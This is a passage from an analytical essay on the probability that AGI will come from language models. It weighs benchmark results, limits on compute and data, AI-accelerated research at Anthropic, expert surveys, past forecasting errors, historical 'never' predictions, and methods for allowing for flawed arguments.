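GDPx, a test released by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 2 November 2026, also found large weaknesses. It gives agents up to eight hours for realistic tasks in 11 fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of them, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, and Astra comes first if the three affected fields are left out. The companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI laboratories, so they benefit when a test reveals gaps. Even so, a score of 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI has arrived, if the definition of AGI includes skilled professional work. The score doesn't show whether progress is slow, because the test has no earlier edition for comparison.

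The test trends come from the same models as the ARC-AGI results, so most of this evidence has already been counted. For reading B, a further likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable under the lenient and middle definitions. Under the demanding definition, the poor results on judgement and the slower gains in real work roughly cancel the benchmark gains, so a ratio of 1 is more appropriate.

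### Limits on data, money and power

Even a reliable trend continues only while developers can increase the inputs, and text may be the first to run short. Under Chinchilla's recipe, a hundred times the computation needs ten times the text, so a developer who used 15 trillion tokens for one model would need 150 trillion for its successor. Under the corrected formula, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters but the same data would have only 29 per cent less avoidable loss, compared with 56 per cent less if the data also grew tenfold. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would have only 52 per cent less.

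Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers might get past this limit by training models on data the models generate by acting in simulations and the real world. This is already practical for programming, where running the code shows whether it works. It is harder for psychotherapy or business negotiations, which leave few records and have no automatic test of success.

Reinforcement learning has a different limit. Its early growth was cheap because developers started from almost nothing. If a first experiment costs $1,000, scaling it up 10,000-fold costs $10 million, but a second 10,000-fold increase costs $100 billion. Toby Ord has estimated that scaling reinforcement learning by the same factor developers had already achieved would take a million data centres and about five times the world's annual electricity generation.

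His estimate is a strong argument against repeating the recent past with the same hardware and algorithms, but both keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. But the efficiency figure comes mainly from image recognition and language modelling, and reinforcement learning may improve more slowly.

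Investment can't grow at 2.5 times a year for long, since a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $98 billion after five years. Progress could continue more slowly after that growth ends. If spending stayed level while the other two factors continued, effective compute would still grow by 4.5 times a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.1 years instead of 1.9. The real slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers need computation to find better algorithms. Some people concluded in late 2024 that weakening returns to pre-training meant the end of rapid progress, but developers soon found gains elsewhere.

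It is just as risky to conclude that developers will always find another source of gains. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think growth might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but they also consider it possible that the present approach will reach its limits by then. For reading B, these limits matter most if the deadline is distant and AGI needs many more hundredfold increases, and they matter little if AGI needs only one.

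### Language models as AI researchers

Language models might also help people invent what the models lack. For example, if today's systems can't keep learning after training, they might write the code and run the experiments that lead to a solution. If engineers then add the new part to a language model, the result falls under reading C, the extended model. But if the research produces a completely different kind of AI, language models will have helped bring about AGI without becoming AGI themselves, and none of the three readings will be true. This possibility therefore raises the probability that AGI will arrive more than the probability that it will be a language model.

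AI laboratories report rapid progress. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These claims are compatible with Naam's 16 minutes, because a system may sometimes complete a task that would take a person several days but succeed reliably only on very short ones.

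METR has examined Anthropic's claims more closely than anyone else outside the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence, which included a small staff survey, did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR then investigated inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but considered that figure very uncertain. METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for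 the overall speed-up.

The public can't fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. However, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the result is somewhat less likely to reflect their own bias.

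In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, the company would not make progress 12 times as fast. If AI made 55 per cent of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half.

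The amount of code a company produces is also an unreliable measure. In a personal analysis, Thomas Kwa of METR considers what would happen if other research work were a strict bottleneck for coding. A reader of Kwa's post worked out that if researchers had split their time equally between coding and other work, and the two had to grow together, even instant coding could only double the output of code. A larger increase would mean either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code is worth less. For example, a company might test many more ideas and still find that the same small share of them are good.

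Sceptics can therefore argue that language models will speed up engineering but never invent their successors, because invention needs judgement that they lack. The failed attempts to design useful tests for METR support this view. METR (2026) used two very different kinds of task when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model, scored by how quickly the model reaches a set target. The other used conceptual arguments that people had rated. Reinforcement learning suits the competition well but conceptual reasoning much less well, so an AI that does research might become excellent at improving the present design without ever working out what should replace it.

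That is a serious argument against AI inventing its successor alone. It is weaker against people and AI doing so together, since people can choose the questions while the models run the experiments. Genewein and colleagues also observe that most past efficiency gains came from many small improvements, and only a few from breakthroughs like the transformer. Small improvements are easier to test automatically, so if continual learning needs a long series of them, language models could help a great deal even without much originality.

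One doubling of research speed also doesn't guarantee another. If AI doubles the pace of research but the next equally large advance needs three times as much work, that advance will take one and a half times as long as the last one, and progress will slow down. If it needs only one and a half times as much work, it will take three quarters as long, and progress will speed up. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it had little confidence in the conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that each step will remain easy enough, which nobody outside the laboratories can yet check.

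Faster research matters most when the question has a deadline. If lasting memory needs 20 more years of work at the old pace, it would arrive after 2040, but at twice that pace it would take about ten years. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 2 in favour of reading C by 2040 seems fair. With no deadline, a ratio closer to 1 seems fair, because researchers would have time to solve the problem at either pace.

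## Using expert opinion and the record of past predictions

Most people can't check the evidence on language models themselves, so it is reasonable for them to ask what specialists think. They will probably come across the claim, made by several news sites, that 76 per cent of AI researchers doubt that language models can lead to AGI. The figure is real, but the researchers were asked a different question.

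### What 76 per cent of respondents called unlikely

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025 as part of a study of the field's future. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded, about 20 per cent of them students. Of the respondents, 67 per cent were mainly affiliated with academia and 19 per cent with corporate research, and 53 per cent were in North America.

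The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of survey respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

Neither answer implies a probability of zero, since most people would call an event with a 10 or 20 per cent chance unlikely. Suppose the 76 per cent put the probability at 10 per cent on average, and everyone else put it at 50 per cent. The overall average would be 0.76 × 0.10 + 0.24 × 0.50, or about 20 per cent. If the first group's average was only 2 per cent, the overall average would still be about 14 per cent, although the median respondent would be close to 2 per cent.

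The question also covered every current approach to AI. Language models are one of these approaches, so anyone who doubts that scaling all of them would be enough should doubt reading B, the scaled-up model, at least as much. But the answers are weak evidence about reading C, the extended model, because adding a new part goes beyond scaling. In the same survey, 61.8 per cent of those who answered a question on human-level reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for it would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. A language model connected to a program that checks proofs might satisfy some of them. The report's chapter on robots and other embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance.

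Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI, and AAAI warned that the embodied AI group was self-selected. If respondents could also choose whether to answer the AGI questions, the 76 per cent figure is based on fewer than 475 people, perhaps those with the strongest views.

News reports made the result sound narrower and more certain. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changed "unlikely" to "will not be sufficient". Ticong (2025) reported in the headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain* that the researchers considered AGI itself an "unrealistic goal". Scientific American's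 *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence* described a question about whether neural networks alone would be enough. Fortune (2025) kept the word "unlikely" but presented the result as support for LeCun. The result supports his remark about "just scaling up LLMs", but not the certainty of his "absolutely no way".

Journalists also overstate how certain AGI is. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* called AGI "a matter of when, not if" on the basis of about 8,600 predictions made between 2009 and 2023. A collection of predicted dates can't support that claim, because people who expect AGI never to arrive have no date to give.

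Some of the reasons behind the 76 per cent are also out of date. According to Live Science, some respondents saw the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released it five months after the survey came out. Henry Kautz, who chaired one of the report's chapters, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

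An older survey did let experts choose "never". In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 AAAI Fellows, a group of distinguished researchers, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses in four categories. A quarter chose "never", and two thirds chose more than 25 years. The question was about AI far beyond human level, built by any method, so the answers don't show how many respondents would have ruled out AGI from language models. But most of the respondents who didn't expect superintelligence within 25 years still thought it would arrive eventually.

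### Surveys that ask when AGI will come

Most other surveys ask for a date. The table includes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts.

| Source and date | Who answered | What has to happen | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, provided science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
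| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | One system passes a list of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The years 2050 and 2047 apply only if this happens before 2100. Multiplying the experts' medians, an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50 per cent chance that it would then come by 2050, gives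 an overall chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. They also gave 2039 as the year with a 25 per cent chance, which becomes roughly 20 per cent overall.

Metaculus gives an earlier date partly because it uses a different test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that test too hard because it involves robotics, but also too easy because it doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters using the same definition of AGI gave it only a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2048.

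Answers also depend on the wording and the year. Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a question can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast in the AI Impacts survey became 13 years earlier. Individual forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters of rapid progress, moved their dates later during 2025 and then sooner in early 2026.

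None of these surveys included a question about whether AGI will come from language models, but their results still limit what someone who accepts them can consistently believe about it. If reading C comes true by 2050, AGI exists by 2050, so P(C) can't exceed the probability of AGI from any source by that date under the same definition. Someone who accepts the 40 per cent estimate and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first AGI would have a language model at its core should give that route a probability of 0.40 × 0.60, or 24 per cent.

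The institute's panel came closest to this question in its written reasons for a forecast about mathematics, where panelists disagreed about whether the design of language models was good enough or needed replacing. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of this by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if checking confirms the proof that Alpoge announced in November 2026, the event will have happened 14 years before that deadline.

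Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in all the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows. The vast majority of the forecasts were also far more cautious than laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so expert opinion doesn't support LeCun's certainty or Brockman's.

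### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI. In 2022 a tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares these forecasts with what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
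|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models produced all of them, so the superforecasters may have made one mistake rather than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 of seeing all four.

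More recent panels made similar errors. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a very hard programming test would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though this meant solving five problems in a set of only 15. In the spring of 2026, experts expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

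Forecasters also sometimes guess too high. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A different group of forecasters was about right on AI benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated revenue growth, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

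These errors don't justify raising every long-range AGI forecast by the factor that would have corrected them. Most of the errors concern benchmarks, and a panel can underestimate test scores while judging correctly how little those scores mean for other human work. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. And the scaling evidence already includes the benchmark gains, so the forecasters' surprise shouldn't count as separate evidence.

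### Things that experts said could never be done

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in his *Cours de philosophie positive* that people might learn the distances, sizes and movements of the stars but could never, by any means, learn what they were made of. He reasoned that people could study the stars only by sight. Two decades earlier, Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element emits and absorbs light of particular colours, which explained the lines, and astronomers were soon identifying elements in the sun and stars. Comte was right that only light reaches us from the stars, but he underestimated how much information it carries.

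The astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted in October 1903 that steel, cloth and wire, driven by steam or electricity, could make a successful flying machine. He pointed out that doubling every dimension of a machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so large machines are harder to lift than small ones. He thought later discoveries might make flight possible. The Wright brothers flew two months later, with a light petrol engine and a better method of control.

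Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he was judging, in which physicists fired particles at atoms, mostly missed, and so put in far more energy than they got out. But the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits sets off others. Physicists achieved one in a Chicago reactor in December 1942.

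LeCun made a comparable claim about language models in January 2022, on an earlier episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. By 2023 ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. A right answer doesn't prove that a model has a reliable picture of the physical world, but it is evidence against LeCun's claim that text did not contain the information. Like Comte, he underestimated how much can be learned from an indirect source. Few books explain that objects move with the table beneath them, but many describe people carrying trays, pushing carts and spilling drinks.

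### Promises that failed and doubts that held

People who predicted success have no better record. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so they were right that machines could do it, but their date was almost three decades too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. By then the best models could pass very hard exams, but they still could not learn from experience as an ordinary employee does.

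AAAI blames over-promising for the "winters" in which AI lost support. People have both overestimated and underestimated neural networks. According to MIT Technology Review, people hailed the Perceptron, a simple network from the 1950s, as a first step towards human-level intelligence. By the 1980s, most of the field had dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, as a dead end.

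Critics have also made predictions that held. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the early successes of rule-based programs would not extend to everyday language and judgement, and decades of slow progress supported his view. In December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Gary Marcus correctly predicted that it would still make things up and would not be an AGI. His broader warning in 2018, in *Deep Learning*, that deep learning as a whole might be approaching a wall held up less well, since the later growth of language models came from that method.

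Marcus's successful predictions concerned one model that was about to appear. Such predictions are much safer than claims about everything engineers might do with a method, because the critic only has to know the weaknesses of existing systems and how slowly those weaknesses change.

### Why some "never" claims last

Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and the French Academy of Sciences stopped considering proposals for one in 1775. The claim that nobody ever will is safe because energy is conserved in every process physicists have measured, so better parts or different materials wouldn't make one work.

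Comte, Newcomb and Rutherford had no such law. Each found good reasons why the methods he knew would not work, and drew a conclusion about methods he didn't know. There were also signs in nature that flying machines and atomic power were possible, since birds fly despite being heavier than air and radioactive atoms release energy without help. Human beings are a similar sign for AGI because they show that a physical system can have general intelligence, though they don't show that a language model can.

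A sceptic about language models might do better to compare them with alchemy. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold by heating and mixing substances. They could never have succeeded, because chemical reactions don't change an atom's nucleus, which determines whether the atom is lead or gold. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold in particle accelerators. A goal can therefore be achievable even if one popular method will never reach it, and LeCun believes this is true of AGI. If next-token prediction is such a method, spending more money and time on it won't produce AGI.

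The sceptic still needs the equivalent of the nucleus, an explanation of why no amount of training could produce the missing ability. The claimed proofs of impossibility were failed attempts to supply one. To rule out reading C, the explanation would also have to cover added parts. Without such an explanation, the denial is more like Rutherford's remark than like the law of energy conservation.

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often "never" claims fail, because people collect them for entertainment. Suppose experts had made 1,000 such claims and 50 turned out to be wrong. A book about foolish predictions would contain only the 50, so its readers might conclude that experts who say "never" are nearly always wrong, when the true failure rate was 5 per cent. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a promise with a date fails visibly when the date passes, while a claim without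 a deadline can be refuted at any time but waiting can never confirm it. The examples of Comte and the others show how a confident expert can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### What a run of failures is worth

In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of success from a record of trials. By his rule of succession, after s successes in n trials the probability that the next trial succeeds is

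(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The derivation assumes that, before any trials, the unknown chance of success in each trial, p, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n, so Bayes' theorem shifts credence towards small values of p. The average of p after this update is 1/(n + 2), the same value the rule gives when s is 0.

Suppose five earlier approaches to AI had each raised serious hopes of human-level intelligence and failed. The rule would give the sixth a 1/7 chance of success, or about 14 per cent. More failures would lower the figure, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

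This result depends partly on the rule's starting assumption that success is possible. Spreading credence evenly over all values of p leaves none for the single value p = 0. A sceptic can fairly object that this assumes what is in dispute. Suppose the sceptic instead starts with a 50 per cent credence that success is impossible and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over all values of p. After n failures, the credence that success is possible has fallen to 1/(n + 2), and the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2)².

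| Failures so far | Laplace's rule | Starting from a 50% credence that success is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |

The right-hand column is a respectable way to reach a very low probability, and it still never reaches zero.

The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that the order of the results doesn't matter. Approaches to AI don't fit these assumptions, since each one builds on the ones before and uses far more computation. It also isn't obvious what to count as a trial. If each year counts as a trial, then after n years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). AI research began in earnest in 1956. Seventy years without AGI would imply a 16 per cent chance of AGI of some kind by the end of 2040, close to what Lindy's Law gives.

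Laplace knew that his rule was only for people who know nothing beyond the past record. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understood what causes day and night would be far more confident. Knowledge can also justify lower odds than the rule gives. If inventors had failed 10,000 times to build a perpetual motion machine, the rule would put the next machine's chance of working at one in 10,002, which is much too high for anyone who accepts the conservation of energy. Knowledge of how something works should outweigh a count of successes and failures, but knowledge of how language models work is still incomplete.

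The AAAI survey and the count of failed approaches suggest a starting credence in reading B of between 2 and 20 per cent. This range sets no deadline and does not account for evidence that has appeared since early 2025. About 10 per cent seems reasonable under the middle definition of AGI. The credence in reading C should be higher, because most of the doubts researchers expressed in the survey were about scaling, not about what engineers might add.

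## Allowing for error in the argument and arriving at a number

Someone who believes they have a decisive argument against AGI from language models should still allow for a mistake in their final figure, even if they see no reason to start from a survey of other people's opinions. The probability is zero or very nearly zero if the argument is right, but people who are mistaken usually find their arguments convincing too.

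### How a flaw in the argument changes the probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it. They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the probability only if the report's reasoning is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

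P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

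An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program calculated in imperial units and another expected metric ones.

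The claimed proofs that AGI is impossible often failed because they modelled the problem wrongly, as the Ingenia theorem did when it treated arbitrary patterns as human behaviour. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a theory, 90 per cent sure that it fits language models, and 99 per cent sure of the calculations should be only 88 per cent sure of the whole argument.

Ord and colleagues also collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, though most were slips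 in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill someone.

Most of these figures come from medicine, where other researchers can repeat a study. Arguments about what a technology will never do are harder to check and depend more on judgement, so they probably fail more often.

Still, a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. An earlier American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. Nobody could observe an Earth that had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After they corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk was even lower than before. P(X | not A) is therefore the probability a person would give to X without the argument, rather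 than 1.

### Does the method prove too much?

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can show with complete certainty that doing so won't destroy the world. They reason that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. AGI from language models is different, because companies are trying to build it and there are plausible ways they might succeed.

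The method also allows for very small probabilities. Lottery organisers can correctly give a ticket less than a one in a million chance of winning, because the calculation is simple and matches the results of past draws. The calculation is unlikely to be flawed, and even if it were, the ticket would still be very unlikely to win.

Correcting an error in the argument could lower an estimate of 40 per cent as easily as raise it. But if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher, and if it is zero, any change would raise it.

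Finally, the method itself might be wrong. Ord and colleagues consider a report that estimates a probability of one in a billion. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the report's method is sound and a 10 per cent chance that the correct figure is one in a million, the overall probability is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### What it takes to stay near zero

Suppose that a sceptic has an argument that rules out reading B, the scaled-up model, if it is sound. The sceptic is 95 per cent sure of the argument and would give reading B a probability of 20 per cent without it. The result is

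0 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. The table shows the result for other inputs.

| Confidence in the argument | 5% if it is flawed | 20% if it is flawed | 50% if it is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 99.5% | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

A sceptic who would put the probability at 20 per cent without the argument must be more than 99.5 per cent sure of the argument to put it below 0.1 per cent. That means no more than one in 200 arguments that seem equally good could be wrong. The published proofs that AGI is impossible have a much worse record, although a sceptic could fairly object that the failure of weak proofs is little evidence against a good one.

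The sceptic could instead lower the second figure. If they would give reading B only 1 per cent without the argument, 95 per cent confidence in the argument is enough to bring the result down to 0.05 per cent. But the reasons for that 1 per cent must not depend on the argument, or the sceptic would count it twice.

### Several arguments for the same conclusion

The best defence of a near-zero figure is therefore to have several separate arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis by Giddings and Mangano of whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce a dangerous black hole. It gives three arguments, each covering the case in which the one before it fails. Giddings and Mangano argued first that such a black hole would quickly evaporate. They then argued that if it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would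 already have caused visible damage. Finally, they showed that if black holes were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Suppose a sceptic has five arguments against reading B, each 80 per cent likely to be sound and enough on its own to rule it out. If the arguments are independent, the chance that all five are flawed is 0.2 to the power of 5, or 0.032 per cent. If the sceptic would give reading B a probability of 20 per cent even if all five were flawed, the overall probability is 0.0064 per cent, or about one in 16,000. The sceptic can therefore reasonably reach a very low number without being nearly certain of any single argument.

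But the result depends on the arguments being independent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all five share one mistake, the probability becomes

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.000064 = 0.0201,

or about 2 per cent, over 300 times as high. To get back below 0.1 per cent, the sceptic must put the chance of a shared mistake below about 0.5 per cent. Five arguments then require almost as much confidence that there is no shared mistake as a single argument required in itself.

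The familiar claims that errors must accumulate, that language models can't solve new problems and that they can't plan all seem to assume that later training won't supply what next-token prediction leaves out. Reinforcement learning weakened several of these claims at about the same time, as one would expect if they shared that assumption. The argument about frozen weights is more independent of the others, because a model could reason well and still remember nothing the next day.

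Several of these arguments also wouldn't rule out reading B even if they were sound. A model that needs far more data than a child might still get full marks if developers can supply the data. Such arguments lower the probability, but they don't belong in a calculation that treats each one as decisive.

### Multiplying a long list of steps

Another way to get a very low figure is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry to a contest on the future of AI. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a much higher standard than the definitions of AGI used for language models, and they expected AGI to arrive well before AI met that standard. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time, so it would be hard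 to dismiss the estimate as an outsider's hostility.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
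| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 11 per cent, and ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. Being slightly too pessimistic about every step therefore makes the final figure far too low.

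Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to do this, but it is hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened. One critic noted that their estimate for war depended heavily on Taiwan, where companies make most advanced chips. If chip production had already grown enormously, Taiwan would probably matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted this criticism and granted that they might have relied too much on where the factories are today.

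Early successes can also make later ones easier. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, thinks automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI. If he is right, AI that can do research would make cheaper computing, better robots and faster learning all more likely.

The list can also include steps that aren't necessary. Suppose a builder needs five parts, and each has an even chance of coming in under budget. The chance that all five do is 1 in 32, but the whole project has about an even chance of coming in under budget, because savings on one part can cover overruns on another. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips. A critic made this objection with a similar example, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their conditional probabilities already allowed for it.

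Their list also included events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. The critic who questioned the estimate for war suggested adding three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs made by an early and expensive AGI, and a surge of investment. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the total rises from 0.4 to about 14 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it is still about 3 per cent. The critic admitted that such events would be less likely to succeed if the world were decades behind schedule, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including them was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

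The formula for argument error applies to the whole list. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the list is badly wrong, and the probability in that case would be 10 per cent, the total is 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 2.3 per cent. This is still low, but it is almost six times the original estimate of 0.4 per cent.

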